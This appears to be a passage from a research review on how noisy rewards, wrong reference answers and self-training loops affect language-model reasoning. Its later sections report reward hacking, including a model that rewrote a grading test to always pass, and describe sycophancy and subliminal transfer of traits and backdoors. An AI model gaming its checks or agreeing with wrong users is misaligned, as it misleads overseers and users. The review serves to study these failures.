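Yang and colleagues also tracked the model's most common answer to each problem during training. When half the reference answers were wrong, the most common answer was correct increasingly often at first, on both correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. The mislabelled problems fell behind only later. They probably improved at first because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that improves its reasoning on one problem also helps on similar ones.

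They give a condition for this to happen. Let r be the share of wrong references, G_c and G_n the average strength of the updates from correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and γ a measure of how much progress on one problem carries over to another. Correct answers gain ground on mislabelled problems as long as

$$r < \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

The limit is 50% if both kinds of update are equally strong and progress carries over fully (γ = 1), and a third if only half of the progress carries over. The proof also assumes that the model initially gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong reference, so it doesn't cover mistakes that start out more probable than the right answer, which are the most likely to pass an answer filter.

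The early improvement suggested a way to repair labels during training. After a few passes through the data, the method replaces a reference with the model's majority answer if the share of samples giving that answer has been rising and it was also the majority answer in most earlier votes. More than 90% of the answers chosen this way were correct. When half the references were wrong and active, the method raised average maths accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%.

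That gain depends heavily on how fast the share has to rise. At the five other thresholds Yang and colleagues tried, accuracy was between 35.4% and 37.4%, so nearly all the gain disappeared. A wrong answer that the model gives increasingly often would also satisfy both conditions.

### Why some models tolerate more

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found models more tolerant of wrong answers than Zhu and Kang did, although they also used wrong answers that the model favoured. The reference for each mislabelled problem was the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most models performed nearly as well with up to 30% of references wrong as with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% wrong, while Llama models got worse from 50%. Qwen models also got worse from 50% on graph puzzles, which their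 original training had probably covered much less.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and Kang's losses were also small at low noise levels, and a loss of a few points is easy to miss on a training curve. The studies also chose problems differently. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts, so the model was always capable of finding the right answer. In their runs, wrong references generally lowered the training reward, whereas in Zhu and Kang's it more than doubled. Training on a model's own mistakes therefore does not always produce the easy rewards behind the "confirmation bias loop".

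Llama's training reward in maths was almost the same however many references were wrong, so it fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones. A model judge also found that the reasoning in Llama's correct solutions supported the answer much less often than in Qwen's. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers. This would explain its fragility, because a wrong reference is no harder to learn than a right one if the working has little to do with the answer.

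To test the effect of earlier training, Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on about 43,500 long reasoning traces. The resulting model could improve even when 70% of the reference answers were wrong, which the standard instruction-tuned version could not. Fine-tuning on the traces alone wasn't enough. Rahman and colleagues call the traces "verified", but the check they describe covers only the final answers, so these were answer-matched traces. In this case, training on such traces helped protect the model from wrong reference answers later.

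### The threshold for learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when learning should continue despite errors in the reward. Suppose a checker accepts right solutions at a rate TPR (the true-positive rate) and wrong solutions at a rate FPR (the false-positive rate). The difference, J = TPR − FPR, is known as Youden's index. Under GRPO, the average advantage of a right solution exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case, the share p of wrong solutions then changes over time as

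$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, the share of wrong solutions shrinks. If J is zero, nothing systematic happens, and if J is negative, wrong solutions take over. In other words, learning continues as long as the checker accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones.

Researchers tested the effect of wrong answers by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipping the unit-test verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

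| Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Around J = 0, accepting 60% of wrong solutions instead of 50% took the model from a slight improvement to almost complete failure. The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong solutions reduces accuracy more than rejecting right ones.

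The title refers to a stronger claim, that noise affects only how fast a model learns and not its final accuracy. In the theory, every run with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy, and halving J roughly doubles the time it takes. The experiments stopped after two passes through the data, with the noisy runs still behind, so they don't show whether those runs would have caught up. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and with that penalty, the same theory implies that noise lowers the final accuracy too.

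Random errors seem fairly harmless in practice. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), flipping all the rewards for up to 20% of programming problems lowered accuracy by less than one point, and flipping them for 30% lowered it by about two points. The theory also fits most of Lv and colleagues' results. Qwen2.5-7B could still learn with 40% of the rewards reversed, where J = 0.2, and stopped learning at 50%, where J is zero. The theory doesn't explain why Llama collapsed at 30%.

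A wrong reference makes the checker reject every right solution to that problem, so J is negative there whenever any wrong solution matches. Learning can continue only if progress on the other problems outweighs this harm. As a rough estimate, let s be the chance that a wrong solution to a mislabelled problem matches its reference. Over the whole dataset, J = (1 − r) − rs, which is positive when r is below 1/(1 + s). With s = 0.3, the limit is 77%. This estimate fits Yang and colleagues' finding that active labels caused a collapse at 90% but not at 70%. It fits Zhu and Kang's result less well, because their model's first attempts improved even when every reference was wrong. The estimate is a single average and leaves out side benefits such as learning the answer format.

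*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) objects that J doesn't account for the pattern of the errors, and that systematic errors can slow learning or make it plateau or collapse in ways J doesn't predict. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker also accepted any wrong response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Such responses would be rare at first, so J would start close to 1, but the model could learn to write the word every time.

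The studies that found tolerance mostly used random errors, while Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes, which explains much of the dispute. A wrong reference is also less dangerous than the "python" loophole, because reproducing one wrong answer earns no reward on the next problem. Gupta and Joshi therefore group wrong references with errors that reduce accuracy gradually. Wrong references could be more dangerous if many are wrong for the same reason. If an answer key regularly leaves out people who leave a class, a model that learns to make the same mistake is rewarded on every such problem. Zhu and Kang's wrong references all came from one model and probably included repeated errors of this kind, but we can't determine from accuracy scores alone how much of the loss those errors caused.

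## Do errors grow when a model is retrained on its own output?

Repeated training can make an error more common, but in most experiments errors persist or fade rather than keep growing. Errors could grow when rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is run in a loop, as in STaR, because the trained model writes the traces for the next round. Any flaw that became more common in the first round is then more common at the start of the second.

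### A shortcut over two rounds

Suppose a model uses a sound method on 80% of its attempts and a shortcut on the other 20%. The sound method takes many steps, and mistakes in those steps lead to a wrong answer in 40% of the attempts that use it. The shortcut is easy to carry out but gives the right answer on only some problems. As in the earlier calculations, assume that the developer keeps every trace whose final answer matches the reference answer, that the model fits the kept traces perfectly, and that its choice of method carries over to new problems.

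If the shortcut gives the correct answer on 90% of the training problems, 100 attempts produce 48 correct answers from the sound method (80 × 0.6) and 18 from the shortcut (20 × 0.9). The shortcut therefore makes up 18 of the 66 kept traces, or 27%. In the second round, the model uses the shortcut on 27% of its attempts, and the same filter raises that share to 36%. If the shortcut gives the correct answer on only 30% of the problems, its share falls to 11% after the first round and 6% after the second.

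| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut works on 90% of problems** | | | |
| Use of the shortcut | 20% | 27% | 36% |
| Accuracy on all training problems | 66% | 68% | 71% |
| Accuracy where the shortcut fails | 48% | 44% | 38% |
| **Shortcut works on 30% of problems** | | | |
| Use of the shortcut | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| Accuracy on all training problems | 54% | 57% | 58% |
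| Accuracy where the shortcut fails | 48% | 53% | 56% |

In the first case, the overall score rises in every round while the model gets worse at the problems that expose the shortcut.

Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of the shortcut against the sound method by f/p, where f is the share of training problems on which the shortcut works and p is the success rate of the sound method, so the filter spreads the shortcut only when f is greater than p. With f = 0.9 and p = 0.6, ten rounds would take the shortcut from 20% to 94% of attempts. But if training also makes the model more careful and p rises above 0.9, the shortcut starts to decline. Flaws should therefore spread most easily in models that often make mistakes with the sound method, on training sets where few problems expose the flaw.

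Limiting the number of traces per problem also helps. If every problem has equal weight, use of the shortcut in the first case levels off at 75% of attempts, because problems where the shortcut fails still yield sound traces.

In *RL-STaR*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) prove that flawed steps disappear from the kept traces under certain conditions. For example, suppose a problem has two steps with two options each, and a model picks the right option 60% of the time. It reaches the right answer if both steps are right (36%) or if both are wrong and the errors cancel (16%), so 31% of the kept traces are flawed. A wrong step leads to the right answer only if the other step is also wrong, so it is kept less often than a right step. After a perfect refit to the kept traces, the model gets each step right 69% of the time, and the flawed share falls to 16%, then to 4% after another round.

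The proof assumes that the model does better than chance at every step, or all but one, and that its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. A misconception violates the second assumption because it produces the same wrong step every time. Chang and colleagues confirmed the decline in small models on toy tasks, such as converting the numbers up to 7 into binary. They also tried uneven errors and saw faster progress, but that version also gave the model a better start, so it wasn't a test of misconceptions.

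### Results from earlier loops

In practice, most of the gain comes in the first few rounds. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) trained Google's PaLM 2 models on up to ten answer-matched solutions per problem. Like Zelikman and colleagues, they restarted from the original model each round. On the competition dataset MATH, their largest model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so solutions from the retrained model were slightly more useful than extra solutions from the original one.

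On programming problems, a second round lowered the test score while the training score kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 training problems. A build-up of programs that pass the training tests by luck would produce the same pattern, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues also tried STaR's method of giving the model the answer as a hint, which substantially increased the number of false positives.

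*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) continued training from the latest model in each round. Accuracy rose at first, from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K for Llama-2-7B, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Over the same rounds, the model's solutions became less varied and its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem fell.

Such a plateau isn't necessarily caused by accumulating flaws, because loops with a much better filter can also level off. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026), a four-billion-parameter model wrote short programs that transform text. The model saw two examples of each transformation, and a program became training data only if it also worked on examples the model hadn't seen, a check that few programs could pass by luck. In one run on the easier tasks, the gain in the share of tasks solved within eight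 attempts still shrank from 6.4 points in the first round to 2.3 in the second. On harder tasks, the gains were 3.2 and 3.9 points. Training had mostly made rare successes more frequent, and with 64 attempts per task, the original model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four training runs.

### A planted false belief

Researchers need to know what an error is to follow it through a retraining loop, so Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, created one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to read "at most n" as "fewer than n" and to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, so that it took the "2nd smallest" number to be the third smallest.

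For each misreading, they used 500 questions with worked answers that stated the false belief and 500 examples containing programs with the same mistake. Afterwards, the model misread "at most" in 92% of its answers to test questions and "the k-th smallest" in all of them. A weaker version, with a fifth of the examples, gave 75% and 99%. The training loop then ran as follows:

1. The model writes new tasks, each with a one-sentence description, a program that carries it out, and an input.
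2. The output of a program on that input becomes the reference answer.
3. The model sees only the description and the input, and writes eight traces.
4. A filter keeps the tasks on which between one and seven traces match, with up to two matching traces for each.
5. The researchers train the latest model further on these traces and use the result for the next round.

The source of the reference answer made a large difference. In one arm, it came from running the model's own program, which couldn't reveal the mistake because the model had written its misreading into the code. In the first round with strong planting, the reference contained the misreading of "at most" on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds, the model answered between 0% and 3% of the test questions correctly. This setup resembles training on majority-vote references, where the model also supplies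 the reference answers.

In another arm, a copy of the model from before the mistake was planted wrote the program for the reference answer. The share of right answers rose from 3–5% to 23–58% after three rounds, and to 88% in a run that continued for six. Chauhan and colleagues regard this as an upper limit on what an independent reference can do, because they already knew that the model writing it didn't share the mistake.

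The misreading didn't clearly grow, even when the reference answers supported it. It fell from about 92% to 81% in the two runs where it was strongly planted, and rose from 75% to 83% and 88% in the two where it was weakly planted. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to a drop in other counting mistakes.

A correct reference was sometimes not enough to fix an error, because the model misread "the k-th smallest" so consistently that hardly any of its traces matched the reference. In one run, only one task of this kind passed the filter in the first round, and the misreading fell only from 100% to 96% over six rounds. Ordinary RFT has the same limitation. In one other run, the misreading fell to 61% after a slow start, and the researchers don't know why.

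Running code is a much better check on beliefs about the code itself. Python rounds 54.5 to 54, but the untrained model rounded such numbers the wrong way in about 61% of its answers. Training on the results of running the code reduced this to 4% in both runs. When the model's own unchecked predictions were used as the references, the error rate ended at 67% in one run and 42% in the other. The drop to 42% may not be due to those references, because training on unrelated tasks lowered the rate to 37% in one run.

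### Flawed reasoning behind the correction

Chauhan and colleagues audited the training data and found flawed reasoning even where the reference answer was right. They examined 840 kept traces about "at most" from the arm with independent references. In 95 of them (11%), the model listed a number above the limit and still reached the right count. In 241 (29%), it began by stating the false belief. One trace reads "the values below 9 are 7, 1, 13, 7, so there are 4". The right count is 4, but the model wrongly included the 13 and left out a 9 from the original list, so the errors cancelled, as in Trace 2 of the German course problem.

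After the correction, the model made a different mistake more often. When the list didn't contain the limit, the model often counted the next number above the limit, for example by including a price of 17 among the prices of at most 16. It overcounted in 1% to 7% of its answers on such lists before training, and in 18% to 38% after three rounds. A test that used only lists containing the limit would not have detected this mistake.

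The flawed traces could have taught the model this new rule, but the choice of tasks could explain it equally well. Only 4 of the 10,924 tasks about "at most" had a list that didn't contain the limit. In terms of the two-round example, f was close to 1, so the filter had almost no chance to suppress the rule. The researchers asked for more such lists, but the planted model wrote none in 2,061 checkable tasks. It often changed the description instead, for instance by adding that the limit itself doesn't count.

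At the same time, the original cancelling errors became rarer on lists with the limit, the kind of problem the model was trained on. Before training, 13 of the strongly planted model's 21 right answers on these lists included a number that was too high. After three rounds in one run, only 16 of 467 did. In the same run, a related mistake, overcounting, rose from 7% to 38% on lists without the limit, which were missing from the training.

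These results come from one small model and at most a few hundred training examples per round. The planted examples also followed a fixed template, which explains why the model never left the limit out of a list. Without planted examples, it left the limit out of about half the lists it wrote for ordinary tasks of this kind.

### Problems gained and lost

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, followed individual problems instead of a known error. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds of 256 problems each and compared three sources of training data. The first arm used the model's own traces whose answers matched its majority vote, which was right on 70% to 81% of problems. The second used the model's own traces whose answers were correct. The third used traces with correct answers from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Each arm trained on 205 to 254 traces per round.

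The test consisted of 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. Before training, the model had solved 22 of them at most five times in 1,408 attempts, and it had never solved 10 of those 22. The table shows the number of these problems on which its success rate rose by more than chance would explain. Where a cell has several numbers, each is from a separate run.

| Training traces | Change in accuracy (points) | Gains among the 22 rarely or never solved | Gains among the 10 never solved |
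|---|---|---|---|
| Own, matched to majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Own, matched to true answers | +1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Larger model's, matched to true answers | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 | 3, 4, 2 |

The larger model's traces were clearly more useful on the 22 hard problems. On the 10 that the smaller model had never solved, they led to gains on five different problems across the three runs, compared with two for self-training, a difference that could be due to chance. The result agrees with Strozzi's finding that self-training mostly strengthens what a model can already do. It provides little evidence about flawed reasoning, because all three arms selected traces by their final answers. The larger model probably helped by supplying methods that the smaller model rarely produced.

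Self-training also made the model worse at many problems. Xu and colleagues tested it on 1,163 maths problems that it had previously solved about half the time. After training with true answers as references, the model went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding on 149 problems, and from mostly succeeding to mostly failing on 106. With majority votes as references, there were 145 such gains and 88 such losses. Repeated tests of the model before self-training showed about 10 gains and 8 losses, so measurement noise explains only a small part of the losses. Average accuracy still rose from 55.0% to 60.6% with true answers and to 59.0% with majority votes.

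The researchers chose these problems because the model's answers to them could easily switch between right and wrong, so losses on an ordinary test set would be smaller. Wrong reference answers can't be the main cause, since the arm with true answers lost at least as many problems. False positives could have contributed, but the researchers graded only the final answers.

A fourth arm used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning, and on the harder problems all three runs collapsed into endless repetition. In one run, vote accuracy rose from 78% to 85% just before an update that left 96% of the test answers cut off at the length limit, so developers can't rely on vote accuracy to predict a collapse.

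### Traits without a filter

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that training models on their own unfiltered text is roughly idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes little. They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. They then fine-tuned the initial model on text from the model with the trait, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on text from the result, and so on.

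Another language model scored each trait from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait. Most traits stayed about the same or faded, and one lasted for 20 cycles without growing. When models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification.

The rare cases of growth were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples, but almost disappeared when they started with 26. They repeated one such case ten times with the same starting model and different random choices, and the trait never grew again. Flattery grew again in five of ten repeats. Growth also tended to ruin the model's text, and the superstitious model ended up writing little but emojis.

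The main exception was direct preference optimisation (DPO). Roe and colleagues paired text from the latest model, as the preferred example, with text from the initial model, as the rejected one. Traits often grew steadily while the text stayed fairly coherent when they continued training the latest model in each cycle, but the growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the initial model.

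These findings are consistent with the evidence on reasoning errors. Without a filter, training on a model's own samples changes little on average, so a trait should stay roughly constant, and imperfect copying can make it fade. An answer filter favours some traces over others, much as DPO favours one kind of text, and the traits did grow under DPO. The fact that traits stay stable without a filter is therefore weak evidence that errors will stay stable under answer-matched training.

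The planted misreading of "at most" hardly grew, although the reference answers favoured it. But with strong planting, it had little room to grow because it already appeared in more than nine out of ten answers. The filter also dropped every task on which all eight traces matched, and those were the tasks on which the model made the mistake most consistently.

Restarting from the initial model probably offers less protection against a reasoning shortcut than it did against traits under DPO. In the two-round example, the kept traces contain more of the shortcut than before, so a fresh model can learn it from them. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the previous round's model on programming. They found similar scores on the benchmark they trained for, but the restarted model did substantially better on a second benchmark. They counted only programs that passed the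 tests, so it is unclear whether restarting also reduced the number of flawed solutions.

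## Can traces teach bad behaviour when every answer is correct?

Traces can teach bad behaviour even when every answer is correct, at least in experiments designed to test this. Besides mistakes in the working, such as spurious steps in mathematics, a trace can contain a bad aim, such as a plan to trick the test that grades the solution. If the model drops the plan and gives an honest answer, a filter that checks only the outcome keeps the trace, and training on it makes such plans more likely.

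A model that passes a check without doing the task is reward hacking, which Anthropic defines as taking actions that earn high reward but violate the intent of a request. In one task used in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model had to write a program that finds the largest number below n that divides n, and it could see tests for n = 3 and n = 7. The right answer to both is 1, so the model wrote a program that always returns 1 and added a comment that this was to make the test pass. The program is wrong for n = 8, where the answer is 4. A program with an accidental bug might also pass these tests, but it wouldn't count as a hack, because it wasn't written just to pass them.

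### Honest programs with suspicious reasoning

The most direct test comes from ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems with the test cases attached. One test case in each problem was wrong, so a model could pass them all only by writing in a special case for the wrong one. The experiment had three steps:

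1. The model wrote solutions under an instruction to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution". It hacked the tests in 28% of these solutions.
2. The researchers drew ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and used another language model to find any remaining hacks. They also read many of the solutions themselves and removed two or three hacks that the other model had missed. This left 146 examples.
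3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, but without the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training examples, hacking fell, as we would expect from training on honest solutions.

The programs were honest solutions, but much of the reasoning was about the tests. Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. One trace identified an error in a test that gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considered adding a condition to get around the error, but the final program returned the true minimum. Another trace included a plan to return the wrong number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but the final program was an ordinary maximum function.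 That trace resembles a false positive in mathematics, where flawed reasoning accompanies a correct answer.

Removing the instruction matters because fine-tuning changes the scores of unlikely tokens most. Sentences about passing tests are likely after an instruction to pass them at any cost, but much less likely without it. Training without the instruction therefore does more to make the model think about the tests unprompted. The model probably hacks more because its programs tend to follow its reasoning, as one reader of the post suggested.

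This account also fits the results of training other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot before the training. The honest programs apparently influenced those two models more than the suspicious reasoning did. But every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

The researchers also report that training on honest solutions without the instruction led to nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. But the ordinary training kept the instruction in the examples, so the model could learn to hack only when told to, which makes the comparison less striking.

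"Perfect labels" here means that the examples contain no hacks, but some of the programs are still wrong. One of the ten randomly chosen solutions in the post is meant to count the swaps needed to sort a list of 0s and 1s. It counts the 0s before each 1 instead of the 0s after it, so it returns 0 for the list [1, 0], which needs one swap. Bugs like this are unlikely to explain the rise in hacking, but they mean that not every answer in the experiment was correct.

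The experiment covers one small dataset and one kind of task, though a multiple-choice version gave a similar result. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Still, developers sometimes generate traces under one prompt and train on them under another, as STaR did with its hints.

### Visible reasoning or a hidden signal

The instruction could also have affected the solutions in ways that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered such an effect and called it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes their design. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of owls or a tendency towards harmful behaviour, writes text on an unrelated subject. The researchers remove anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a "student" model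 on the rest. As a control, they fine-tune a second student on text from a model without the trait.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained the student only on reasoning traces with correct answers, and it still picked up the teacher's trait. If this happens in ordinary training, checking the steps as well as the answers wouldn't prevent it, since the steps could all be valid.

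*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* cites the effect's spread to other models as evidence that a hidden signal is not the only cause. Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, although it can cross between models if the prompts are varied enough (*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, 2026). The effect on hacking was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the examples, so a hidden signal may have contributed there. Readers of the post proposed a simple test, training on the programs without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that it would be valuable.

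The visible reasoning seems the likelier cause, partly because subliminal learning is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. Each of their training sets had 10,000 number sequences, about seventy times as many examples as the hacking experiment used.

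The effect also depended on using the standard opening prompt from training. In one set of runs, a student model trained on text from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 9% before training. Without that prompt, the figure was 13%.

Africa and Mani (2026) also struggled to produce the effect in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Fewer than a fifth of their 25 attempts passed on a measurable preference, but they used only 50 training examples, so their result is weak evidence against the effect.

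Other results suggest that the effect extends beyond number sequences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reproduced it with filtered program code and traced it to a single direction in the model's internal activity, which the teacher and student shared. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that new capabilities and backdoors (behaviours set off by a particular trigger) can also pass to a student. The main condition for subliminal learning is that the teacher and student share a starting point, as they usually do in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It is still unclear how often the effect would matter in ordinary training on mathematics.

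### When the filter accepts the hacks

In ordinary training, some hacks stay in the data because a solution that tricks the check also passes a filter based on that check. Khalifa and colleagues built a task that let them count such solutions. The model has to combine a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test. A separate calculation, not used in training, shows whether the solution really reaches the target.

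OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 traces for this task, and 15,599 passed the test. About 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, were hacks that nobody had asked for. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it occasionally rewrote the test to accept anything.

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on the traces that passed, then used reinforcement learning with the test result as the main reward. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, the hacking rate rose to 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and it exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Neither model learnt to hack when trained with reinforcement learning alone.

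One trace from the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows the habit. The model had to reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, which is possible (83 − 96/6 − 10 = 57). After a few failed attempts, it wrote that an exhaustive search of simple combinations had found nothing, and it replaced the test with one that always passes.

The filtering formula helps explain how such a small share could grow so much. Suppose a model hacks on 1% of its attempts, a hack always passes, and an honest attempt passes half the time. Each ideal refit to the passing traces doubles the odds of hacking, so ten rounds would raise the share of attempts that are hacks from 1% to 91%. If the model never hacked, this process couldn't make it start. Reinforcement learning favours the same traces, although its updates aren't ideal refits. The advantage of hacking also shrinks as honest attempts pass more often, which may be why the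 Qwen3 models, which are probably stronger at mathematics, took longer to start hacking.

The best evidence that the hacks caused the problem is a control run in which Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model actually solved about 78% of the problems.

The same fine-tuning had less effect on some models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B had hacking rates below 20%. To test whether smaller models needed more examples, the researchers built training sets of 2,000 traces in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B then reached a hacking rate of about 80% with each set, but got there faster when more of the traces were hacks. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at roughly 50% with the other two. It had reached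 60% with reinforcement learning alone, so training on mostly honest traces may have made it hack less.

Fine-tuning may also influence which hack a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no such examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models also differ in size, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

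The habit carried over to other programming tasks in a different form, with models writing programs that copied the answers from visible tests. A model judge looked for these hacks on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On harder problems from LeetCode, the final share was 10% to 14%. These rates are approximate because the judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, but the increases on HumanEval are too large for judging errors to explain.

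EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* had much more trouble teaching Qwen 3 models to hack than *Countdown-Code* did. It used about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, and the Qwen 3 models rarely transferred the habit to new exploits unless asked to hack. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models transferred it much more readily. In *Countdown-Code*, a single trick works on every problem, which probably makes hacking unusually easy to learn.

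A model can't edit the reference answer to a maths problem, so ordinary answer matching offers no equally reliable way to cheat. The rapid growth of hacking in this experiment is therefore more relevant to training on code and agent tasks, where a model may have access to the files used to grade it.

### Agreeing with the user

Africa and Mani give an even simpler example of correct answers teaching bad behaviour. They fine-tuned models on about 20 examples in which a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor and the model confirms it. Because the user was always right, nothing in the data discouraged the models from always agreeing. They then tested the models with wrong proposals, such as 8 instead of 6 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, and the models agreed in 78% of cases on average. That average excludes runs in which the training failed to produce the habit of agreeing.

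This tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong is called sycophancy. Africa and Mani tested whether a form of rejection sampling would reduce it. The sycophantic model generated several answers to each prompt in a new set, a separate "reward model" scored them for quality, and they fine-tuned the sycophantic model on the highest-scoring answers. They ran this experiment five times on each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

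Sycophancy fell in only 2 of the 20 runs and rose by 1.5 percentage points on average. Runs with no change count as failures to reduce it, which matters for models that already agreed almost every time. Because the average increase is also small, the result is good evidence that this kind of selection doesn't remove sycophancy, but weaker evidence that it increases it. A reward model also scores more than whether the final answer is correct, so a filter based on reference answers could behave differently.

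Africa and Mani ran the same test on models they had trained to hack rewards. Hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, by 6.2 points on average, which could be due to chance. They also tried five other ways of producing the new training answers, most of which also selected or revised the model's own output. With these methods, hacking usually fell in smaller models, but it fell in none of ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, where it rose by 23 points on average. The researchers suggest that larger models hack more consistently, so selecting for consistent answers preserves the hacks. They had used fine-tuning to train the models to have all of these habits, so habits that arise naturally may respond differently.

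## Why do models sometimes improve on flawed traces?

Most flawed traces still contain many valid steps, and traces written by another model are often easier to learn from than human solutions. Training on flawed traces can therefore do more good than harm, and in some experiments it has even worked better than training on fully correct solutions. Those experiments are the best evidence against worrying about flawed traces, but most compared traces that differed in other ways besides correctness, and few checked whether the trained model's reasoning was sound.

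### Wrong answers against human solutions

In *Shape of Thought*, Gemma-2-27B-IT wrote 64 solutions to each training problem. Where both right and wrong answers existed, the researchers randomly picked one solution of each kind. They then fine-tuned smaller models on either the right-answer solutions or the wrong-answer ones. They used GSM8K, MATH, the programming set MBPP, and Countdown, which has the same kind of number puzzle as *Countdown-Code* but no human solutions. The scores below are the highest each model reached during training.

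| Task | Model | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Answer-matched traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16% | 36% |
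| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18% | 34% |

Wrong-answer traces beat human solutions in every row that has both. Answer-matched traces did better still on everything except GSM8K, so these results don't support dropping the answer filter. Wrong-answer traces had a small lead on GSM8K, which may come from how the problems were selected. The large model rarely failed on GSM8K, so only 594 wrong-answer traces were available, and the problems it failed on were probably harder than average. The 594 answer-matched traces came from a random sample of all the problems it had solved.

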